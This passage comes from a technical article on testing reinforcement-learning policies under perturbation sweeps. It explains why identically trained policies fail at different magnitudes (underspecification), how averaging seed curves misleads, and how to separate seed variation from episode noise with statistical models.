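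With several disturbances at once, the failure point becomes a boundary. Level-set methods search for it one test at a time, using a statistical model that predicts the result at untested conditions and how uncertain each prediction is. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, used this approach for reinforcement-learning policies that control a simulated paper mill and a chemical plant. They give each policy a score that combines constraint violations, the worst outcomes and recovery time, and count a score below $h = 0.8$ as a failure. The next test is at the conditions $x$ with the highest value of

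$$-|\mu(x) - h| + b\,\sigma(x) + c\,w(x),$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted score, $\sigma$ its uncertainty and $w$ how likely those conditions are in use. The constants $b$ and $c$ set the balance. The formula favors tests close to the predicted boundary, where the model is unsure and the answer matters for deployment.

The search needed 152 test runs on average. Straddle, an older method that doesn't weight by likely use, needed 185, so the weighting reduced the number of runs by about 18%. The paper's headline claim of twice the efficiency is relative to methods that needed 280 to 320 runs.

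Jang and colleagues run fresh scenarios drawn from the expected operating conditions to calibrate a cautious upper bound on each policy's risk. They don't estimate the overall failure rate from the search runs, because the search deliberately chose difficult conditions. They deploy a policy if the bound is at most 5% and reject it if the estimated risk itself is above 5%. In between, they abstain and use a conventional controller. Of the policies the method approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. When the real conditions differed from the expected ones by 30%, the unsafe share rose to 19.4%.

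The statistical model assumes that the score varies smoothly with the conditions, and Jang and colleagues expect it to work for up to about five to ten disturbances. A sweep over one disturbance rarely requires the model, because testing widely spaced levels and then one extra batch around the failure point also locates that point and gives a curve that is easy to plot.

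## Why identically trained policies fail at different magnitudes

Ahmed also built a more robust path-finding network and fine-tuned it three times, changing only the random seed. The three policies perform almost the same on average over the 21 perturbation settings, but differ more in their worst setting.

| Fine-tuning seed | Mean success, 21 settings | Success in the worst setting |
|---|---|---|
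| 42 | 94.6% | 72.5% |
| 7 | 95.1% | 75.8% |
| 123 | 94.6% | 84.2% |

The means lie within half a percentage point of each other, while the worst results span almost 12 points.

All three policies start from one checkpoint, which had already trained on attacked observations, and differ only in the last 50,000 training steps. The test is also small, with 30 episodes of four agents per setting, so a success rate near 77% has a standard error of 3.8 points if the agents succeed independently and 7.6 points if all four always succeed or fail together. The three worst results have a standard deviation of 6.0 points. Ahmed ran every policy on the same maps, which removes some of the luck from the comparison, but chance could still explain much of the gap. Larger studies show the same pattern more convincingly.

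### What training leaves undetermined

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy using rewards from the states that the policy visits. Those rewards don't directly train its actions in other states, so two networks with different starting weights can act alike in the states they visit during training but differently elsewhere. The policy also shapes its own training data. A robot that learns early to stay upright rarely leans far over, so it gets little practice at recovering from a steep lean. A robot that stumbles for longer gets more practice, even if both end up walking equally well.

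*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training conditions. These models may behave very differently under other conditions. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) traces the idea to the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 described the "Rashomon effect", in which many different models fit the same data about equally well.

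In a simple epidemic model, for example, infections initially grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. A $\beta$ of 0.3 with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a $\beta$ of 0.4 with five. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but infections peak at about 30% of the population with the first and about 15% with the second. An algorithm that fits the early data will return one of these pairs, or another with the same growth rate, depending on where its search starts.

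If policies that differ only in their training seed fail at different magnitudes, training allowed several solutions and the seed determined which one each run found. This is underspecification, which differs from a plain mismatch between training and test conditions. With a plain mismatch, such as when training rewards only one way of walking and it doesn't work on slippery floors, policies from every seed should fail in much the same way.

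#### The 2020 stress tests

The best-known measurements come from 2020 image classifiers rather than policies. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, on the ImageNet photo collection, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned a larger model, BiT, 30 times from a single pretrained checkpoint, varying the seed and how the new weights were initialized. They tested all 80 models on ordinary photos, on photos with each of several corruptions at its strongest level, and on ObjectNet, a set of photos showing objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across models in brackets.

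| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 models | BiT, 30 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 models have nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photos, but the standard deviation of their accuracy is more than 20 times as large on pixelated photos. Sampling error can't explain this increase, because with 50,000 test images it contributes only about 0.2 percentage points at the models' accuracy on pixelated photos.

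Accuracy on ordinary photos did not reliably predict which models would be robust to corruption, and accuracy under one corruption did not reliably predict accuracy under another. In both cases, the 95% intervals for the correlations included zero. If policies behave similarly, a tester can't use nominal success rates to find the seed that tolerates the most sensor noise, and that seed won't necessarily tolerate the most friction.

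#### Consequences for claims of superiority

A later simulation study of medical imaging worked out how seed variation affects comparisons between models. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, start from the usual standard error of a difference between models A and B, which reflects only the choice of test images, and add the variance between training seeds:

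$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \mathrm{SE}_{\text{test}}^2 + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2.$$

$\delta$ is the standard deviation of a model's score between seeds. Sanchez and colleagues set it to one percentage point for both models and ask how large an observed lead must be for the probability that the true order is reversed to fall below 5%. With their typical values for outlining organs or tumors, the lead on 100 test images must be about 2.7 points if seeds make no difference and 3.5 points if they do. With unlimited test images, the required lead shrinks to zero if seeds make no difference, but only to $1.645 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 2.3$ points if they do. They conclude that one model needs a lead of more than about 3 points in practice.

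Their one-point figure comes from studies with test sets of only 16 to 188 cases, and they expect seed variation to be smaller on larger sets. But the formula also applies to success rates, and $\delta$ can be far larger than one point at a cliff. If $\delta$ is 10 points for both recipes, a comparison of one policy from each needs a lead of 23 points, however many episodes the tester runs.

### Five policies with five failure points

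An invented system shows how policies can be identical in training and still fail at different magnitudes. Its state is a single number $x$, which the policy should keep at zero. Without control, $x$ grows by 10% per step. The policy counteracts this with an effort $u$:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t + u_t.$$

A push sets $x$ to $m$. Suppose that the policy from seed $s$ never uses more effort than $U_s$ in either direction. Its strongest response to a positive $x$ is $u = -U_s$, so the state moves back toward zero only if

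$$1.1m - U_s < m, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m < 10\,U_s.$$

Above that magnitude, the state grows even at full effort, and every step makes recovery harder.

Suppose that training with five seeds produces policies with usable efforts of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0. Each policy applies $u = -1.1x$, which returns the state to zero in one step, unless this would exceed its usable effort, in which case it applies its full usable effort. While $x$ stays within 0.6 of zero, the required effort is at most 0.66, so all five policies take the same actions. If training never goes beyond that range, they all earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor a usable effort of 1.0 over 0.7. Yet the policies fail at magnitudes of 7, 8, 9, 9.5 and 10, respectively.

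After a push of 8.5, the policy with an effort of 0.9 brings the state to 8.45, then 8.395, and reaches zero after 31 steps. With an effort of 0.8, the state goes to 8.55, then 8.605, and never returns to zero. If an episode counts as a success only when the state reaches zero within 20 steps, all five failure points drop by about 15%.

Suppose also that the motor cannot deliver an effort above 1.0. No policy can then recover from a push of 10 or more, so the fifth policy is already as robust as the hardware allows, while the first leaves 30% of the motor's strength unused. Better training could raise the failure points of seeds that fail well below this limit of 10, but if every seed already fails just under it, only a stronger motor would help.

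### Why seeds disagree most at the cliff

Each policy in this example goes from certain success to certain failure at one magnitude. Real degradation curves fall more gradually because episodes differ. To imitate this, let the strength of the push vary between episodes, following a normal distribution with mean $m$ and a standard deviation of 1.7. The five policies then have these success rates:

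| Usable effort | Failure point | Success at $m = 4$ | Success at $m = 8.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 | 96.1% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 99.1% | 34% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 99.8% | 57% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 99.9% | 68% |
| 1.0 | 10 | 100.0% | 78% |

The policies are the same in both columns, but at 4 they look almost equally good, and at 8.7 the best succeeds about five times as often as the worst. The slope of the curve makes the difference. If the curves have the same shape $F$ and differ only in their failure points $\alpha_s$, with average $\bar\alpha$, then

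$$p_s(m) = F(m - \alpha_s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{SD}\big[p_s(m)\big] \approx \big|F'(m - \bar\alpha)\big| \times \mathrm{SD}(\alpha_s).$$

The five failure points have a mean of 8.7 and a standard deviation of 1.2. At a magnitude of 8.7, the success rate of a policy with the average failure point falls by 0.235 per unit of magnitude, so the formula predicts a spread of $0.235 \times 1.2 \approx 0.28$, or 28 percentage points. At a magnitude of 4, the success rate falls by only 0.005 per unit, so the predicted spread is 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points.

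The actual standard deviations in the table are 25 and 1.6 points. The formula treats each curve as a straight line over the whole spread of failure points, which is a poor approximation at magnitude 4, where most of the variation comes from the weakest policy beginning to fail. It still correctly predicts that success rates will be similar across seeds in nominal conditions but differ at the cliff. Far beyond the cliff, success rates are similar again because every policy fails.

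#### A humanoid on a soft mat

Hardware tests in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) fit this pattern. Cha, Cha and colleagues trained walking policies for a 180 cm, roughly 100 kg humanoid robot, using three methods with several seeds each. The first method varies physical parameters such as friction and mass during training. The second relies mainly on random forces. The third adds disturbances from small neural networks with random weights, so they depend on what the robot is doing.

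In the laboratory, policies from all three methods followed speed commands about equally well. Cha and colleagues then had the robot walk across a gym mat 6 cm thick. The first method's policies fell with every training seed. The second method's policies crossed the mat with some seeds but fell or veered badly off course with others. The third method's policies crossed it with every seed.

The first and third methods' policies may vary between seeds as much as the second's, even though the mat test shows variation only in the second's. The test uses a single level of softness. The first method's failure points may all lie below that level and the third's all above it, with as much spread as the second's. Measuring the spread would require a series of increasingly soft mats.

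The result also depends on the time limit. In a one-minute simulated test with soft, uneven ground and altered feet, all three seeds of the first method fell within 6 seconds. Two seeds of the second method fell, one after 12 seconds and the other after 52, and all seeds of the third walked for the full minute. With a 10-second limit, every seed of the second method would have passed.

The 2020 image results need similar care because D'Amour and colleagues report them only for the strongest level of each corruption. The ResNet-50 models' accuracy varied by 2.4 points on pixelated photos and only 0.7 on blurred ones, but blur had already reduced accuracy to 10%, so the models may have differed more at a milder level. Dividing the spread in success by the slope of success against magnitude gives the spread in magnitude, which is fairer to compare but takes more seeds and more care to estimate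 well.

### Different strategies for the same task

The five invented policies use the same strategy at different strengths, but real training runs can also find different ways of doing a task. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm with PPO to put a peg into a hole. They rewarded the arm for reaching the peg, bringing it close to its goal and completing the task, but did not specify how to turn the peg the right way round.

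With some seeds, the arm learned to drop the peg above the hole and grasp it again at a better angle. This works in the simulator, but it needs precise timing and a gripper that responds exactly as expected, so it often fails on a real robot. The simulator's success rate alone doesn't show this weakness. A sweep over gripper delay would probably reveal it, but a sweep over table friction might not.

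Yin and colleagues dealt with the problem by training several policies, adding noise to their actions in simulation and keeping the one that succeeded most often. They found that success under noise correlated well with performance on the real robot, though they give no figure for the correlation. They then used the selected policy as the teacher for a second policy that works from camera images. On the real robot, the second policy inserted the peg in 85% of 41 attempts, but only 22% of attempts succeeded without a repeated grasp or insertion. Because the teacher was the best of several seeds under one kind of noise, a typical seed may do worse.

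Different strategies can also change the shape of the curve. If one policy regrasps the peg in mid-air and another turns it while holding it, gripper delay may sharply reduce the first policy's success rate and hardly affect the second's. The slope formula then no longer applies, because the two curves are not shifted copies of each other.

### Fragile policies within a single run

The policy a training run produces also depends on exactly when training stops. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) measured how much a single update to the weights can change a policy's return. For a simulated four-legged robot, they took 600 policies, saved at ten points in each of 20 runs for each of three training algorithms. From each policy they made 1,000 alternative next updates, each computed from different training data, and ran every updated policy for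 1,000 steps. The simulator and policies were deterministic and the starting state was fixed, so any difference in return came from the update.

Policies with the same average return differed widely in how often an update made them collapse. Rahn and colleagues count an updated policy as collapsed if its return is less than half the most common return in its group of 1,000 updated policies. Many policies never collapsed, while others did after up to roughly 10% of updates. On a one-legged hopping task, they compared two policies with similar returns. One leaned as it hopped and was sometimes faster, but it often failed after an update. The other hopped upright, sometimes more slowly, and was very stable.

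The failures were sudden. Rahn and colleagues compared successful and failing policies that were each one update away from the same original policy. Both usually collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a misstep. A two-legged walker then fell, which ended the episode. A running robot, whose episodes don't end when it falls, got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered.

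This study changes the weights, not the environment, so it doesn't show that fragile policies have lower failure points under sensor noise or friction. A link with motor noise is plausible, since a small change in the weights also changes the actions slightly. A tester can check for this by sweeping the last few checkpoints of every run. If failure points differ as much between neighboring checkpoints as between final policies from different seeds, much of the spread between seeds may reflect when each run stopped.

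Rahn and colleagues also blended the weights of two policies in varying proportions. When the policies came from different runs, the blends often had very low returns. When they came from the same run, returns almost never collapsed, even if the policies were hundreds of thousands of updates apart. The researchers suggest that each run specializes in one family of behaviors, which would fit the different peg-insertion strategies. But the blending result is weak evidence for this, because two networks can behave identically with their neurons in a different order, and blending those can also fail.

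#### Small differences that grow

Feedback between a policy and its environment can turn a tiny difference into a different outcome. In the invented system, the policy with an effort of 0.9 fails at 9. After a push of 8.99 or 9.01, the state's distance from that threshold grows by 10% per step. The two states are only 0.2 apart after 24 steps, at 8.9 and 9.1. After 50 steps they are at about 7.8 and 10.2, and the first is recovering while the second no longer can. The rate of this exponential separation is called the *Lyapunov exponent*, here $\ln 1.1 \approx 0.095$ per step.

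In a chaotic system, nearby trajectories separate exponentially but stay within a limited region, as the joint angles of a walking robot might. The invented system is not chaotic, because its states either return to zero or grow without limit. Rahn and colleagues liken their results to an earlier finding of sensitive dependence on initial conditions in a pole-balancing task, but their own experiments vary the policy's weights and do not establish that the robots' motion is chaotic.

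This sensitivity makes single episodes hard to predict, so two nearly identical policies may succeed from different starting states. Over thousands of episodes, however, the random gains and losses largely cancel. A lasting gap between two seeds' success rates requires a difference that favors one policy more often than the other, such as a slightly weaker correction. In the invented system, losing 0.05 of usable effort lowers the failure point by 0.5, ten times as much, because the policy uses the weaker correction at every step.

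### When seeds agree

Some models give the same result with every seed because their design guarantees it. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, Wang (2026) studied networks that predict how objects will move. The networks are *equivariant*, which means rotating the input rotates the prediction by the same amount. Wang trained them on a limited range of orientations and divided their error on the worst unseen orientation by their error on the familiar ones. The ratio was 1.00 for all five seeds. For ordinary networks, the ratio varied between seeds, from 9.8 to 15.2 (median 12.7) in a block-pushing task and from 8.1 to 23.2 (median 17.2) in a task with three-dimensional objects.

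The agreement follows from a short proof. If $\hat z$ is the prediction, $z$ the true result and $R$ a rotation, then

$$\|R\hat z - R z\| = \|\hat z - z\|,$$

because rotation doesn't change distances. The ratio is therefore 1 for any weights, including untrained ones, and Wang accordingly treats the measured value as a check that the code is correct. The guarantee doesn't make the error small, and it covers only the symmetry built into the network. Seeds could still differ under sensor noise or delay. Wang's ratio also measures prediction error, which needn't translate directly into success rates.

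#### How far broad training can help

Training on more varied conditions can have a similar effect without a special design. When Wang gave the ordinary networks rotated copies of their training data, covering the full range of orientations, the error ratio fell to between 1.06 and 1.46. Most of the weakness therefore came from orientations missing from the training data.

More variation in training reduces the spread between seeds only if it reaches magnitudes where their policies differ. In the invented system, if training includes pushes of up to 9 and the policy learns to recover from all of them, its usable effort must be more than 0.9. Every failure point then lies between 9 and 10, whatever the seed. Training with pushes of up to 5 would not rule out any of the five policies, because all five already handle them. Without the motor's ceiling, policies from different seeds could still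 fail at widely different magnitudes above 9.

Training against a broad range of disturbances might explain why every seed of Cha and colleagues' third method crossed the mat. During training, random networks could disturb each joint by up to 50 newton-meters. These disturbances depended on the robot's motion, and varying friction or mass can't reproduce them. But the experiment used only one mat, so it can't show whether the method reduced the spread of failure points between seeds or raised their average.

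#### What a shared starting point hides

Seeds can also agree because their policies were fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. Suppose the checkpoint in the invented system has a usable effort of 0.8 and fine-tuning only visits states near zero. No episode requires more effort than that, so fine-tuning may leave the limit unchanged, in which case every seed will fail at 8. A different checkpoint might give policies that all fail at 9.5, so the close agreement would show only that the seeds started from the same checkpoint.

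Models that start from the same checkpoint can also respond differently to changed inputs. The 30 BiT models came from one checkpoint, yet their accuracy varied by 1.9 points on photos with changed contrast and by 0.1 on ordinary photos. D'Amour and colleagues saw the same pattern in a system that detects eye disease. Ten models that differed only in their initial weights for fine-tuning varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test.

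Their experiment with BERT, a language model, separates the two sources of variation. They trained five copies from scratch and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. They then measured how closely each model's associations between occupations and gender matched US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models. Differences between the five copies were larger than fine-tuning alone would produce, with an $F$ statistic of 9.66. For groups of 20, this puts the share of the variance that comes from the starting copy at about

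$$\frac{F - 1}{F - 1 + 20} = \frac{8.66}{28.66} \approx 30\%.$$

The other 70% arose during fine-tuning. Five copies are too few for a precise estimate, but someone who fine-tuned only one of them would have seen most of the variation but missed a substantial part.

Reinforcement-learning runs for language-model agents often share a starting point. *MLToolBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to carry out machine-learning projects and compares reinforcement-learning methods that start from the same fine-tuned model. It tests each trained agent ten times per task without retraining, so those runs don't measure variation between training seeds. Measuring that variation requires several fine-tuning runs from each of several starting models, as in the BERT experiment.

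## Combining curves from several training seeds

A sweep over five training seeds produces five degradation curves, but papers often report only their average, which can look unlike any of the five. The invented policies from the last section fail at magnitudes of 7, 8, 9, 9.5 and 10 because they use different amounts of effort. If every push has exactly its stated strength, each policy succeeds in every episode below its failure point and in none above it.

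| Magnitude | Policies that succeed | Mean success |
|---|---|---|
| Below 7 | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| 7 to 8 | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 8 to 9 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 9 to 9.5 | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 9.5 to 10 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Above 10 | 0 of 5 | 0% |

The mean declines in steps from 7 to 10. A plot that joins a few tested levels with straight lines shows a gradual decline instead, even though no policy in the group declines gradually.

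The mean success rate of 40% at perturbation magnitude 9.2 comes from two policies that always succeed and three that always fail. When a policy fails, trying it again is therefore useless, but switching to one of the two successful policies works. If all five policies each succeeded in 40% of episodes, the mean would be the same, but a second attempt with the same policy would often help.

Psychologists met the same problem when they averaged the learning curves of animals and people. *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning research, traces concern about averaging to the 1930s, when Krechevsky argued that researchers must study each animal individually. Many animals go from novice to expert quickly, but at different times, so the group's average rises slowly. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts Estes's warning in the 1950s that infinitely many kinds of individual curve can produce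 the same mean curve. In the article's example, people have to discover a rule for sorting objects. Each person may discover it suddenly, but the average at any moment mixes people who have found the rule with people who haven't.

How much averaging distorts a sweep depends on how steep the individual curves are. Suppose each policy's success falls along a normal S-curve with standard deviation $w$, and the failure points follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$. The mean curve is then a normal S-curve too, with standard deviation

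$$\sqrt{w^2 + \tau^2}.$$

With $\tau = 1.2$ and individual curves of width $w = 0.3$, the mean curve has a standard deviation of 1.24 and about a quarter of each policy's slope. With $w = 1.7$, the mean curve has a standard deviation of 2.08 and about four fifths of each policy's slope. Fitting one logistic curve to the pooled counts of all seeds has the same problem as averaging, because the fitted width mixes how gradually each policy fails with how much the policies differ.

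### Plotting every seed

The simplest remedy is to draw each seed's curve as a thin line, optionally with the mean as a thicker line on top. Five or ten lines are easy to read. Next, the tester finds each policy's failure point, then summarizes these points. For the five policies, the summary could give the median (9), the range (7 to 10), and all five values, since listing them takes less space than explaining an error bar.

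Averaging the curves and then finding the 50% crossing can give a different answer from finding each policy's failure point and then averaging. The difference is small for these policies: the mean curve crosses 50% at 9, and the average failure point is 8.7. But if three policies failed at magnitude 2 and two at 10, the mean curve would drop from 100% to 40% at 2 and stay there until 10. It would cross 50% at 2, while the average failure point would be 5.2, where no policy fails. Only the list of failure points or the plot with every seed would show that this recipe has two kinds of outcome.

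Some entries in the list may be "above 12" or "below the first level", because those policies have no failure point inside the tested range. An ordinary average can't be computed with such entries, but the median still can if fewer than half the seeds lie above the range and fewer than half lie below it. Leaving out the seeds that never worked would make the recipe look more robust than it is.

To compare the shapes of the curves, the tester can shift each curve sideways so that all the failure points line up at zero, then average them. Psychologists do something similar with "backward" learning curves, which line up learners at the moment each one reached a set standard. When each level has few episodes, this method makes the average look steeper than the policies' true curves, because lining up noisy curves where each appears to drop also lines up some of the noise.

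#### The share of seeds above a bar

Policies from different training seeds can average about 80% success even when some fall well below it. If the strength of the push varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 1.7, as in the last section, the five policies succeed in 50%, 72%, 88%, 93% and 96% of episodes at magnitude 7. The mean is just under 80%, but only three of the five policies reach 80%. For someone who needs the next training run to produce a policy that reaches 80%, that three-in-five fraction is more relevant than the mean.

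Plotting the share of seeds that meet the bar at each magnitude shows how often the recipe produces an acceptable policy. For the five abrupt policies, this curve is identical to the mean curve in the table above. The table is therefore correct as long as its last column is labeled "share of policies that still work" and is not read as the behavior of one policy.

A *performance profile* does the same with the bar on the horizontal axis. At one fixed condition, it plots the share of seeds that score at least $x$ for every $x$ from 0 to 1. Wong (2026), in *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task*, drew such profiles for simulated robot arms trained with PPO, using 16 training seeds per method on two of the tasks. The method under study starts some training episodes from saved states just before the step that the arm currently finds hardest. Wong tested the policies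 without perturbations, so this isn't a sweep, but the profiles reveal something that the averages conceal. These are the results for opening a drawer:

| 16 seeds per column | Ordinary training | With the new starting states |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| Median score | 73.2% | 80.7% |
| Seeds scoring 80% or more | 5 | 9 |
| Worst seed | 55.0% | 10.9% |

The score here is how far the drawer opened relative to the goal, not the share of successful episodes. The method nearly doubles the number of good policies but also produces some very bad ones, so the two means are almost equal and don't show its effect.

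Sixteen seeds give only a rough profile. The exact 95% interval is 11% to 59% for 5 out of 16 and 30% to 80% for 9 out of 16. These intervals overlap, so the difference in the share of good policies could be partly luck, and the result for the worst seed comes from a single run.

On a second task, lifting a cube, the 16 ordinary training runs split into two groups. Seven learned the task and nine ended with scores of 15% or less. The mean score across all 16 is 43%, with a standard deviation of 47 points, so an error bar of one standard deviation would extend below zero. With the new starting states, 14 of the 16 runs learned the task.

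Wong's headline figure for each method is the *interquartile mean*, which drops the best and worst quarters of the seeds and averages the rest. On the lifting task, it rises from 36% to 99% with the new method. With 16 seeds, it drops the four worst, so the two runs that failed under the new method don't affect the 99%. The ordinary mean, 85%, includes them. The interquartile mean is a stable measure of typical performance, but a robustness study should not use it alone, because it can leave out the failed runs that such a study is meant to find.

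### Separating seed variation from episode noise

Two kinds of luck affect the average success rate at one level. The training seeds may have produced unusually good or bad policies, and the episodes may have gone unusually well or badly for those policies. With $S$ seeds and $n$ separate episodes per policy, the variance of the average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S} + \frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{S\,n},$$

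where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of the policies' true success rates and $\overline{p(1-p)}$ is the average binomial variance of one episode. More seeds reduce both terms. More episodes reduce only the second, so the variance can never fall below $\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2/S$, however long the tests run.

Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, where they test robots on randomly arranged shelves. Their "seed" fixes the arrangement of a shelf rather than a training run. Repeating attempts on one shelf can't show how the robot would do on other shelves, just as repeating episodes of one policy can't show how other training runs would turn out.

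#### A worked level

Suppose five policies, each tested in 100 episodes at one level near the cliff, succeed 95, 90, 60, 20 and 10 times. The average is 55%. Someone who pools the results as 275 successes in 500 episodes gets a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{500}} \approx 0.022,$$

and a 95% interval of 0.55 ± 0.04. This treats the 500 episodes as if they came from one policy with a success rate of 55%, and there is no such policy.

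If each policy counts as one observation, there are five values: 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10. Their standard deviation is 0.39, so the standard error of their mean is $0.39/\sqrt5 \approx 0.175$. With five values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, and the interval is 0.55 ± 0.48, eleven times as wide as the pooled one.

That interval runs from 0.07 to 1.03, but a success rate can't exceed 1. The calculation assumes that the policies' success rates follow a bell curve, whereas near a cliff they tend to be close to 0 or 1. Cutting the interval off at 1 would remove the impossible values without fixing that assumption. The interval's width does show that five seeds provide very little information about the recipe's average success at this level.

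Bootstrapping the five policies gives an interval from 0.24 to 0.86, which stays inside the possible range. But the interval is too narrow, because the resamples can only reuse those five policies. Even when the values follow a bell curve, a nominal 95% bootstrap interval from five values contains the true mean only about 85% of the time.

Almost all of the uncertainty comes from differences between the policies. The observed variance between the five success rates is 0.1525, and episode noise accounts for about 0.0013 of it, less than 1%. Running infinitely many episodes per policy would reduce the standard error only from 0.1746 to 0.1739. Spreading the same 500 episodes over 20 policies, 25 each, would narrow the interval to about ±0.19 if the new policies varied as much as the old ones.

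Of course, 15 more training runs cost far more than 500 episodes. If one training run costs as much as $c$ test episodes, the most precise average for a fixed budget comes from testing each policy in about

$$n = \sqrt{c\;\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}}$$

episodes and spending the rest on more seeds. For this level, with $c = 10{,}000$, that is about 90 episodes. In the nominal condition, where the policies might differ by only one percentage point and succeed in 95% of episodes, the same formula gives about 2,200. So seed variation calls for fewer episodes per policy at the cliff than in the nominal condition, provided that the aim is the recipe's average and not an accurate curve for each policy.

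#### When all the policies share their starting states

Running every policy from the same $n$ starting states makes comparisons between policies more precise, but it adds a third term to the variance of the average success rate. If some starts are harder than others for every policy, a set with unusually many hard starts lowers all $S$ success rates together. This adds about $\sigma_{\text{start}}^2/n$ to the variance, where $\sigma_{\text{start}}$ is the standard deviation of success rates across starts, and training more seeds doesn't reduce it. With 20 shared starts and a $\sigma_{\text{start}}$ of 30 points, this term contributes a standard error of 6.7 points whether there are 5 policies or 50. The episode term shrinks because it no longer includes the variation caused by start difficulty.

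A sweep tests policies from the same training seeds at every perturbation level, so a bootstrap of the whole sweep should resample whole policies, keeping each policy's results at all levels together.

### A model with one failure point per seed

Separate intervals at each level ignore the fact that the same policy produced the results at all of them. A *mixed model* fits all the levels and seeds at once and gives each policy its own failure point. For episode $i$ of the policy from seed $s$, at magnitude $m_{si}$, the logistic version is

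$$\log\frac{P(Y_{si}=1)}{P(Y_{si}=0)} = \frac{\alpha + a_s - m_{si}}{\beta}, \qquad a_s \sim N(0, \tau^2).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the failure point of a typical seed, $a_s$ is how far the failure point of the policy from seed $s$ lies above or below $\alpha$, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of failure points between seeds, and $\beta$ is the width of the drop in each policy's success rate. The model therefore separates $\tau$ from $\beta$, whereas averaging the curves mixes them. If a policy fails some of its unperturbed episodes, its curve also needs an upper limit below 100%, as in a fit to a single curve.

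At the worked level, success rates vary widely between policies. With $\beta = 0.91$, the value fitted to a single policy earlier, a policy that succeeds in 95% of episodes has its failure point 2.7 units above the tested magnitude, and one that succeeds in 10% has it 2.0 units below. Averaging the five policies' failure points gives a typical success rate of 60%, with a 95% interval from 9% to 96%. The interval no longer includes impossible values, but it's almost as wide as before because there are still only five seeds.

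The 60% is the success rate of a typical policy, while the 55% is the average over policies. They differ because the logistic curve is not a straight line, so a paper should say which one it reports. To get the average from the model, the tester has to average the curve over the distribution of $a_s$.

#### Why a few seeds can't pin down the spread

The model estimates $\tau$ from the differences between seeds, and five seeds provide only five failure points. For the values 7, 8, 9, 9.5 and 10, the standard deviation is 1.2. Even if the tester knew all five values exactly and they came from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from 0.7 to 3.5, so the training recipe could produce policies with very similar failure points or very different ones. Running more episodes makes each failure point more precise but does not narrow this interval.

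A standard maximum-likelihood fit tends to underestimate $\tau$ when there are few seeds. It may return exactly zero, which makes the seeds look identical and the other intervals too narrow. A Bayesian fit avoids the zero by assuming which values of $\tau$ are plausible, but with five seeds that assumption affects the answer. Reporting the fit under two or three different assumptions would show how much.

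In *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a mixed model to analyze robot-arm policies that learned from demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. They altered the training images and tested whether the resulting mismatch between the two camera views is harmful. The study covers seven simulated tasks, mostly with five to seven training seeds per condition, and the main evaluation has 20 episodes per policy. On the logistic scale, the model adds the effect of the training condition, an effect $u_t$ for the difficulty of task $t$, and an effect $v_{ts}$ for chance variation in training run $s$ on that task. The seed effect is specific to each task because seed 1 on a drawer task and seed 1 on a bottle task produce unrelated policies.

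In one comparison, the image of the target object was displaced by 10 cm in both cameras, either in the same direction or in directions at right angles to each other. The success rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when the directions differed, with a 90% interval from 0.6 to 6.3. The analysis used 2,940 episodes from 147 policies on seven tasks, and the model's intervals account for this grouping.

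The fitting method affected the widths of their intervals. For the effect of giving the two cameras different backgrounds and lighting, a fast approximation gave a 90% interval 3.5 points wide, while a slower, more thorough simulation gave one 5.5 points wide, with nearly the same central estimate. The thorough method's interval was at least 20% wider in seven of ten comparisons. In another comparison, the maximum-likelihood fit was *singular*, which for a model of this form means that it estimated one of the variances as zero or very nearly zero.

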